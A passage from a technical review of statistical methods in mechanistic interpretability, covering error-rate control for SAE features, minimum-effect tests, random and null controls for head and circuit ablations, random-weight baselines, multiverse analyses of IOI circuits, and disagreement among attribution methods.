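| 99% | 99.2% |

All three are above the nominal level, as the theory predicts. The last figure reflects four misses in 500 runs, too close to the expected five to tell whether the true rate is slightly above or below 99%. The simple version's intervals are so wide that they never missed in any setting. None of these runs involved picking the best of several candidates, so they test the protection against early stopping but not the correction for selection.

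Asiaee suggests controlling the false discovery rate instead of using the Bonferroni division. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) does this for SAE features. The gambler's money is an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values keeps the top *k* features if the *k*th-largest e-value is at least *m*/(*k*α), and it is valid under any dependence between features. The e-values come from ablations, so each finding is about the effect of ablating a feature.

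On IOI in GPT-2 small, Khera's procedure kept 6 of 89 candidate features at a 5% target, which required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Gaussian knockoffs kept none, but this may reflect the threshold rule rather than a lack of signal. Enkhbayar's rule requires a fraction to be at most 5%. The numerator is never less than 1 and the denominator is the number of selected features, so the method must select at least 20 features or none, and it would miss a behaviour that depends on only six.

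### When no effect is exactly zero

All these error rates count a finding as false if the true effect is zero. But a trained network is deterministic, and changing almost any component moves the logits at least slightly, with exceptions such as ablating an SAE feature that never fires on the prompts. The null hypothesis of no effect is therefore nearly always false, so a correction for false positives protects against an error that rarely occurs.

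Statistical significance therefore depends on how many prompts the researcher generates. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by an average of 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the effect is 0.4 standard errors from zero. With 40,000, it is eight standard errors from zero and remains significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests, although it is still too small for anyone to call the head important.

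Geneticists have the same problem. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which describes software for comparing gene activity, argues that genes are so interconnected that a treatment probably affects most of them a little. With enough samples, a test for any nonzero change will flag genes whose changes are too small to matter.

One reply is to test against a minimum effect size. The null hypothesis becomes that the effect lies between −θ and θ, where θ is the smallest effect worth reporting. For an estimate *x* with standard error *s*, *Topconfects* gives the p-value of one such test as

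$$p(\theta) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| - \theta}{s}\right) + 1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| + \theta}{s}\right)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the *t* distribution. With *x* = 0.15, *s* = 0.02 and θ = 0.1, the estimate is 7.5 standard errors from zero but only 2.5 from the threshold, and with a large sample the p-value is about 0.006. One can then apply Benjamini-Hochberg to these p-values as usual.

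Testing against zero and then discarding small estimates is a poor way to find effects above a threshold. If a head's true effect is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.02, its estimate will exceed 0.1 about 16% of the time. Any such estimate is also more than five standard errors from zero, so the researcher would wrongly report that the effect is above 0.1. *edgeR v4*, which describes another gene-analysis package, warns that such shortcuts can fail to control the false discovery rate.

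*Topconfects* ranks each candidate by the largest threshold that its effect exceeds with a given level of confidence, so the researcher doesn't have to fix θ in advance. Suppose head A has an estimated effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and head B has 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02. Ignoring the correction for multiple tests, the researcher can be 95% confident that A's effect exceeds 0.14 and that B's exceeds 0.19, so B ranks first. This method lowers the rank of large but noisy estimates, which selection inflates most.

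Another reply is to treat the inputs as a sample from a population, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does. The average effect over that population is uncertain, which justifies confidence intervals and a test of whether the average is positive or negative. A null hypothesis of exactly zero is still implausible, because a population average is hardly ever exactly zero either. Asiaee's certificates combine both replies, since they apply to a declared population and use a threshold such as 0.90.

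Researchers can occasionally design inputs that make the null hypothesis exactly true. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) used videos of a ball on a plain background to look for features that respond to motion in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. They arranged the starting positions so that, in every frame, the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same average activation in every frame, so its expected covariance with speed is exactly zero. The covariance measured in a finite set of videos can still differ from zero by chance, so screening many features still requires a correction. When the researchers erased the flagged features, the results were mixed and did not consistently differ from the results of erasing static features.

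Minimum-effect tests have less power than tests against zero. If the true effect is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, the margin is 0.05 instead of 0.15, so the standard error must be a third as large to get the same power, which takes about nine times as many prompts.

Small samples can also make a circuit look better. Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance of 0.1 around even odds. Their null hypothesis was equivalence, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against equivalence, and with few prompts even a poor circuit might pass. They did not measure how often this happens. All four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models failed, so low statistical power can't explain those results, but it could explain a pass in a smaller study.

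## What a selected target must be compared with

A correction for multiple tests can show that a head's effect is probably real, but not that the head is unusual. Suppose ablating five selected heads lowers a model's accuracy by 12 points. If ablating five random heads usually lowers it by 11 points, the selected heads matter only slightly more than random ones. Researchers can learn this only by also intervening on targets they did not select.

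### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Random components | Any intervention of this kind has a similar effect |
| Random components from the same layers | The effect comes from the depth of the intervention |
| Components with similar activity | Changing any equally active component would do the same |
| Edits of the same size | The selected target only received a larger edit |
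| The bottom of the ranking | The order of the ranking carries no information |
| An unrelated task | The intervention damages the model in general |
| The same network with random weights | The method gives such results even when the network has learned nothing |

Matching controls to the target on one property leaves their other properties free to vary. Random heads from the same layers may be mostly inactive, for example, so a selected head could beat them just by being active. The lowest-ranked components are usually the easiest control to beat, because they may hardly ever activate.

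Random sets also differ from each other, so a researcher should draw many. If *b* of *R* random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 1,000 it is about 0.001.

### An audit of head ablation

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang ranked the 144 heads on 100 such sequences by how much zeroing each one lowered the log-probability of the right word, then measured the effects of the top five on another 100.

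The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.66. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers. None of these sets reached 0.412.

Because the ranking was so stable, the selected heads were almost certain to beat random ones. The top five heads on one half of the data will rank near the top on the other half, while random heads will mostly rank in the middle. The comparison therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlation of 0.974. Random controls are more informative when the selection score, such as an attention pattern, is a different quantity from the measured effect, such as the damage from an ablation.

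The unrelated task was a harder test. Huang measured how much zeroing the same heads affected additions such as 7 + 12, and subtracted this from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, so the heads affected arithmetic about two thirds as much as copying. Compared with the differences for random heads, this one had a p-value of 0.078. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The selected heads still beat both sets of random heads.

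Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost everything that follows, so a general effect would not be surprising. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads did have a larger effect on copying than on arithmetic (*p* = 0.001).

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports a clearer case of specificity. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 selected heads reduced the score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to zero, but scores on arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed at their usual level. On two other tests of finding information in a text, the same ablation cut scores from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20, while ablating random heads changed them by no more than 0.05.

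### Metrics with no room to fall

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's additions right, so its accuracy on them could not fall. If Huang had measured accuracy instead of log-probability, the ablations would have seemed to have no effect on arithmetic, and any drop in copying would have looked entirely specific to copying. A control task is only useful if the model can do it, because an ablation can't damage an ability the model lacks. Arithmetic is therefore a weak control here, even with log-probability.

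Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, so it can miss partial damage. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other word overtakes it, log-probability falls but accuracy stays the same. A severe failure would lower both.

### What an ablation actually zeroes

Huang also found a mistake in existing code for ablating heads. GPT-2's attention block places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side in one vector, then multiplies this vector by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its slice of the vector before the multiplication. The code zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, when the heads' outputs were already mixed.

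Suppose a block has two heads with outputs 2 and 3, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (5, −1). The correct way to remove the first head is to zero its output before the multiplication, which gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first entry after the multiplication gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

On the copying task, the effects measured by the faulty code correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The correlation in DistilGPT2 was 0.001. Random controls may not expose this mistake, because the code would ablate the random heads in the same wrong way. Huang's corrected code directly checks that an ablation changes only the intended slice of the matrix's input.

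### Visual heads and the choice of random control

Vision-language models answer questions about images. To find the heads that handle visual information, researchers often rank heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image, then check the result with one of two interventions. Steering forces the selected heads to attend to a chosen region and tests whether the answer changes to match. Masking stops them from attending to the image and tests whether the model needs them. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, masking 20 selected heads lowered accuracy at locating described objects by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect.

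Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both interventions to Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 12 versions of the attention score to select 12 sets of 100 heads. The versions differed in three ways:

- The images were comic panels or photos.
- The question identified a panel by its position or an object by its description ("Find the truck.").
- The score counted attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.

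Each test image for steering was a grid of four pictures. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The masking score is how much masking lowers the right answer's probability on an image that shows the right object, minus how much it lowers that probability on an unrelated image.

The table compares each selected set with random sets from the same layers. For steering, it also gives p-values against random sets that match the selected heads in layer and attention to images.

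| Images, question, source of attention | Steering score | Average of random sets | *p*, same layers | *p*, same layers and attention | Masking score | *p*, same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comics, position, last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | 0.095 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| Comics, position, answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Comics, position, question | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
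| Comics, description, last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Comics, description, answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Comics, description, question | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Photos, position, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | 0.86 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Photos, position, answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Photos, position, question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
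| Photos, description, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
| Photos, description, answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Photos, description, question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

Whether the selected heads appear better for steering than random heads depends on how the random heads are chosen. None of the selected sets clearly beat random heads from the same layers, but four beat all 20 random sets that also matched them in attention to images.

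Individual layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a study that drew only one random set could find that its selected heads were much better or much worse than random. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the two earlier studies they re-examined each used a single draw.

Some of their own follow-up tests have the same weakness. On eight other benchmarks, the heads in the sixth row scored 0.288 for steering and their one random set scored −0.117. Despite this large gap, the same heads did not clearly beat 20 random sets in the main test. On another group of tasks, one selected set beat its random set by 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.049. That interval covers variation between test questions, but not the much larger variation between random sets.

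The steering result may also hold only for very strong steering. Kadir and Sonntag used a setting from earlier work that in effect forces all of a head's attention on the image into one region. In a pilot with weaker steering, several selected sets did seem to differ from random ones.

The masking results are much clearer, because masking random heads did almost nothing. The average for the random sets was always within 0.004 of zero. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest selected sets, and each selected set beat all 250. Only these two results remain significant after correcting for testing 12 sets. The others could not have, since they had only 20 random draws each, which can't give a p-value below 0.048.

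The masking score is supposed to cancel out general damage by subtracting the drop on an unrelated image. But the model was already at about chance on those images, so general damage could hardly lower its performance there. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked other groups of heads, including three whole layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None of these groups scored above 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads in the same test. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002, so heavy attention to the image doesn't by itself make a head necessary.

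### Features that pass the null controls

A null control is a candidate that should fail a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one from physics that passes. A simplified model of a physical system is often required to predict its own future. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

SAE features have the opposite problem. The researchers trained SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired. They accepted a label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features, including random directions and features that almost never fire, failed this test, so it seemed sound.

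They then took the features with the strongest labels and ablated them on new data. A feature passed this second test if ablating it harmed predictions of its own token significantly more than other predictions. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. The labels are clearly informative, but more than half of the features did not have the specific effect their labels suggest.

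These failures could also mean that the ablation test is too weak. To check this, the researchers ablated, as positive controls, directions that should affect a particular token according to the gradient. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions but only 40% of the labelled features. Low sensitivity therefore probably explains only some of the failures, although the gradient directions may have been easier to detect. In Pythia-410M, the positive controls often failed, so a feature's failure there means little.

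The researchers also activated features where they were normally inactive. This test supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A single failed intervention is therefore not enough to dismiss a feature.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score also needs a reference point. Besides their tests for equivalence and unnecessary edges, Shi and colleagues proposed three others, two of which compare a circuit with random circuits. They applied all five tests to published circuits for IOI, year ranges, Python documentation and induction (continuing a repeated sequence).

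| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, a circuit must | Published circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other | Keep the null | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Keep the null | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing an edge changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge does, over 90% of the time | Keep the null for every edge | Induction, Python documentation |
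| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Reject the null | All four, for some sizes of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Reject the null | All four, or all but Python documentation, depending on the random circuits |

Two circuits that researchers built into models passed the first three tests, which suggests that a true circuit can pass them.

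Shi and colleagues made each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit had enough edges. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. The test rejects the null at the 5% level only if the published circuit beats at least 96 of them.

The IOI and year-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a task needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit of that size has only about a 0.5% chance of including them all. A circuit that includes all the essential edges will therefore beat nearly all random circuits, even if it also has many unnecessary edges, as these two do.

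The result of the partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits come from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python documentation circuit no longer passed.

Removing a circuit can even do more damage than removing everything. Shi and colleagues found this for IOI and year ranges when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing some of them mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

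### Comparing circuit-based and conventional selection

A target can beat random ones and still be worse than the one a conventional method would choose. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in practical uses such as pruning, which removes a model's least important parts. They pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 30% and measured how much of its accuracy it kept on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

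| Selection method | Type | Accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor (gradient estimate of the loss from removal) | Conventional | 102.7% |
| Learned mask | Circuit-based | 98.6% |
| Attribution patching with an adaptive path | Circuit-based | 92.7% |
| Attribution patching | Circuit-based | 86.6% |
| Integrated gradients | Circuit-based | 57.1% |
| Random | Control | 51.9% |
| Contextual decomposition | Circuit-based | 50.2% |
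| Size of weights | Conventional | 50.1% |
| Wanda (size of weights and activations) | Conventional | 50.1% |

The best circuit-based method nearly matched the best conventional one, while methods of the same type differed from each other by much more. Integrated gradients, which often does better than plain attribution patching at finding circuits, barely beat random selection. Across ten methods in this setting, those whose circuits were more faithful under patching tended to be worse for pruning, with a correlation of −0.78.

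The original model's accuracy was 75.5%, so a model that keeps half of it scores about 38%, which it could get on BoolQ by always answering "no". The methods at the bottom of the table had probably fallen to this level, so the comparison can't show which of them is worst. Each figure also comes from a single run.

In another experiment, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned only the 30% of the model that a selection method ranked as most important. With a learned mask as the method, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%, but training a random 30% raised it to 66.7%, a difference of only nine answers on 300 test questions. The gain with the mask therefore doesn't by itself show that the method had found the right parts to train. Over 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference between selected and random parts was almost exactly zero.

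### Networks with random weights

The other controls all use the trained network, but a researcher can also change the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for this partly because many standard methods give plausible results on networks that have learned nothing. It cites studies in which maps of the important parts of an input still looked sensible after researchers randomised the model's weights. Other studies found accurate probes, seemingly interpretable SAE features and circuits in random networks.

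In the paper's own experiment, a probe on a random network predicted whether film reviews were positive with better than chance accuracy on sentences it had not trained on. The probe has probably found something real, so more data or a stricter threshold would not remove this result. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise words such as "terrible". It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

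The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 70% accurate on the random copies, where chance is 50%. The trained network's result is 30 points above chance, but only 10 of those depend on training. In the paper's analysis of probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

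Passing the test shows that a result depends on training, but not that the network uses the information or that the explanation is correct. Two incompatible circuits can both reproduce a trained model's behaviour, and both might beat every random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes fixing the type of error this test catches as "a low bar".

The test may be especially easy to pass with activation patching. A network with random weights has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John" in an IOI sentence, so a patch has almost no logit difference to restore. Partially trained checkpoints, which the paper also suggests, can be a stricter control. A checkpoint from just before the model learns the task would already have much of the final model's general language ability, so a difference between the two is more likely to be specific to the task.

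## How far conclusions change when the procedure changes

A circuit can pass every control in one study and still have little in common with the circuit that another study finds for the same behaviour in the same model. The difference may come from the researchers' choices of metric, ablation and search method. Researchers can measure how much these choices matter by repeating an analysis with other reasonable choices and comparing the conclusions.

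### Running every combination of choices

In a multiverse analysis, a design from psychology, researchers run every defensible combination of choices. For example, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes 3,072 ways of reanalysing an earlier study. Only six reproduced all four of its results, and about a third gave at least one result in the opposite direction.

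Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same account of the same model. Every option came from a published implementation:

- six discovery objectives, which affect how the search scores edges
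- 22 combinations of ablation type and corrupted prompt
- four output metrics and three thresholds, which determine the circuit's size
- two versions of the prompts, with five random samples of each

Multiplying these gives 15,840 specifications. (A seventh objective crashed every time because of a bug in the software library.) In 8,279 specifications, no circuit passed the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program generated a claim about whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

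Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of specifications that lead to claim *c*, and *N* is the total. Nine equally common claims would give a rate of about 89%.

The actual rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. Mahale's most lenient standard for official documentation would require 80% of specifications to support the same claim. The median overlap between circuits was only 4% of edges.

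### The effect of each choice

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% |
| Output metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, probably because Mahale's four metrics test different things. Suppose a model has two separate paths to the right answer, one through heads A1 and A2 and the other through B1 and B2. One candidate circuit is A1 and A2, and another is A1 and B1. Sufficiency measures how well a circuit works when everything else is ablated. The first circuit works because it contains a whole path, but the second fails because it contains only half of each. Comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing the circuit. Removing the first circuit leaves the B path intact, while removing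 the second breaks both paths. The first circuit therefore gets the top score for sufficiency and the bottom score for comprehensiveness, and the second gets the reverse.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two metrics can also rank explanations in opposite order when the explanations identify which words in a text drove a prediction. They argue that the definition of faithfulness is incomplete and that such metrics fill it in differently, so researchers have to justify their choice of metric by what the explanation is for.

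The table may understate the importance of ablation because it shows the effect of fixing only one choice at a time. The interaction between ablation type and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for 0.7%. Fixing both the ablation type and the corrupted prompt might therefore reduce disagreement much more than fixing either one alone.

### The effect of circuit size

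The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and this range explains much of the disagreement. In particular, the contradiction between "early" and "late" is largely a difference between very large and very small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim. Judging by the counts, it must have been the most common one, "early and distributed", so these make up about 87% of the circuits supporting it. But they contain 15% to 31% of the model's edges, and even 1,000 randomly chosen edges touch every head and MLP in GPT-2 small. Circuits this large are therefore poor evidence that the behaviour is located in early layers.

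Differences in size also lower the overlap. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, and about 18% of all pairs are of this kind.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the claim also left out the size label and specified only the layers. The largest circuits, whose conclusions never flipped, lower the 27.5% average. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 34% and 58%. Published circuits often fall in this size range, including the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for year ranges.

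Comparing circuits of equal size reverses the result for random circuits. Overall, random circuits with the same mix of sizes had a lower flip rate than the ones the searches found (67.7% compared with 73.2%), because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges all led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the random ones disagreed more often (42.3% compared with 27.5%). The searches therefore find something about the model, although their advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges.

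The headline rate has other limits. It covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. The threshold eliminated 52.3% of specifications, including 77.9% of those using sufficiency but only 0.3% of those using comprehensiveness. As a result, 52% of the remaining specifications use comprehensiveness.

A published option may still be a poor one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which recommends multiverse analysis for social science, cites a study with 3.6 billion combinations of analysis choices. A critic objected that most of these combinations were inferior and that the study therefore overstated the uncertainty. Mahale argues that 73.2% is a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. But the rate would fall if the added options mostly supported the most common claim.

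### Many perfect circuits in one network

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because several circuits can meet the same criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. In one network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that each computed it perfectly on their own.

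They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR. The average circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. Many of these are incompatible with each other. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so the matches didn't show which algorithm the network used.

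As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. However, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, so tests on networks with a lot of spare capacity may exaggerate the problem. The circuit search also tested only whether a circuit worked alone. Requiring that the rest of the network fail without it would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits.

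Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, because any explanation that lets them do so is enough. It does matter for a claim that the model uses one particular algorithm.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can also look different without any difference in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a token-copying task: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. They used four bands of prompts, ranging from rarer to more common words, plus a mixed set, and took three samples of each.

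In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average. But in all five models, the overlap between circuits from different samples of the same band was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one band affected that band specifically. They added these edges to those shared by all five sets of prompts. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other sets. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

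They also replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another band. Except in the smallest model, the output matched the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all the bands. It doesn't show that each circuit captures that mechanism, because the test doesn't use the circuits.

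To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. The circuits for these two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

If Mahale's circuits were also versions of one mechanism, their differences would be less worrying. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with these accuracies would agree on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

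$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

Zero means no agreement beyond chance, so Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a low kappa may only mean that circuits make different mistakes on borderline prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found also had low kappas, near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands, yet they worked well on each other's prompts.

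Many of Mahale's circuits also barely do the task. A third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about half of the prompts. A circuit that can't do the task isn't an alternative version of the model's mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every circuit except those from the smallest model kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The two studies are therefore compatible. They also used different models and tasks, and one mainly varied the procedure while the other varied the words.

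To test whether the circuits reflect one mechanism or more, a researcher could keep only those of Mahale's circuits that reproduce the model's answers on held-out prompts, then repeat the transfer test on them. If edges found by one procedure also help under the metrics and ablations of the others, that would support a single mechanism. The researcher would also need a baseline for kappa, computed from circuits that the same procedure finds on new samples of prompts. Another test would be to take two circuits and remove the edges unique to each from the full model, separately and then together. If the model fails only when both sets are gone, it probably has two real pathways.

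### When attribution methods agree

Researchers often defend a ranking by showing that several methods agree on it. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) criticised this practice in research on which words drive a prediction. They argue that without a known right answer, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. The methods they compared mostly disagreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.27. They left out pairs of methods with similar algorithms, which tend to agree anyway. One such pair, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it, reached a correlation of 0.97 in one test.

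In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores for SAE features with the effects of interventions. They trained probes on the SAE features of GPT-2 small to predict whether a film review was positive. They scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction using integrated gradients, gradient times input, and SHAP. SHAP divides the prediction among the features according to each one's average contribution across all possible combinations of the others.

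To measure the actual effects, they steered each feature and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

For a nonlinear probe with 116 features, the three methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effect at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the scores predicted the effect's direction. Those correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03 and could all be due to chance.

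Methods can agree and still be wrong because they can share assumptions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate a model with a simpler function near a given input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. In the SAE study, all three methods explained the probe rather than GPT-2, so they would all give a high score to a feature that the probe uses but GPT-2 does not.

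Methods that share a source of error can give similar scores even when those scores are only weakly correlated with the true effect. Suppose each method's score is the sum of three independent terms: the true effect (variance 1), an error common to all the methods (variance 8) and an error of its own (variance 1). The scores of any two methods will then have a correlation of 0.9, but each will have a correlation of only 0.32 with the true effect.

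With a linear probe, the three methods are identical. All of them give feature *j* a score of

$$w_j\,(x_j - b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $b_j$ its average activation on a background sample. Their agreement is perfect, but the average score still had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effect. The weight $w_j$ alone had a correlation of 0.41.

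The averaging may explain this. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores over 2,000 held-out sentences and took $b_j$ from 100 training sentences in the same dataset. The average of $x_j - b_j$ should therefore be close to zero, and its sign is mostly due to chance. That sign carries over to the scores from all three methods. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, and they did predict direction slightly.

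The study covers one model, one SAE, one layer and one task, and it measures sentiment with just two words. It also doesn't test gradients computed through the language model itself, which Guo and colleagues found accurate for small edits. The results are good evidence against treating agreement as proof, but not against gradient estimates in general.

Agreement is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their band comparison with integrated gradients and reached the same conclusion about the bands, even though the edge overlap between these circuits and ACDC's was only 0.28 to 0.60. The integrated gradients circuits, too, were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on others.

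### What survives a change of procedure

The safest kind of result is an effect measured with a specified replacement, metric and set of prompts, because anyone can repeat the same intervention. A circuit's exact edges, size and faithfulness score usually change with the procedure. Claims about which layers matter are only moderately stable, even among circuits of equal size. Broader conclusions can change too, as they did for SAE steering when researchers selected different features.

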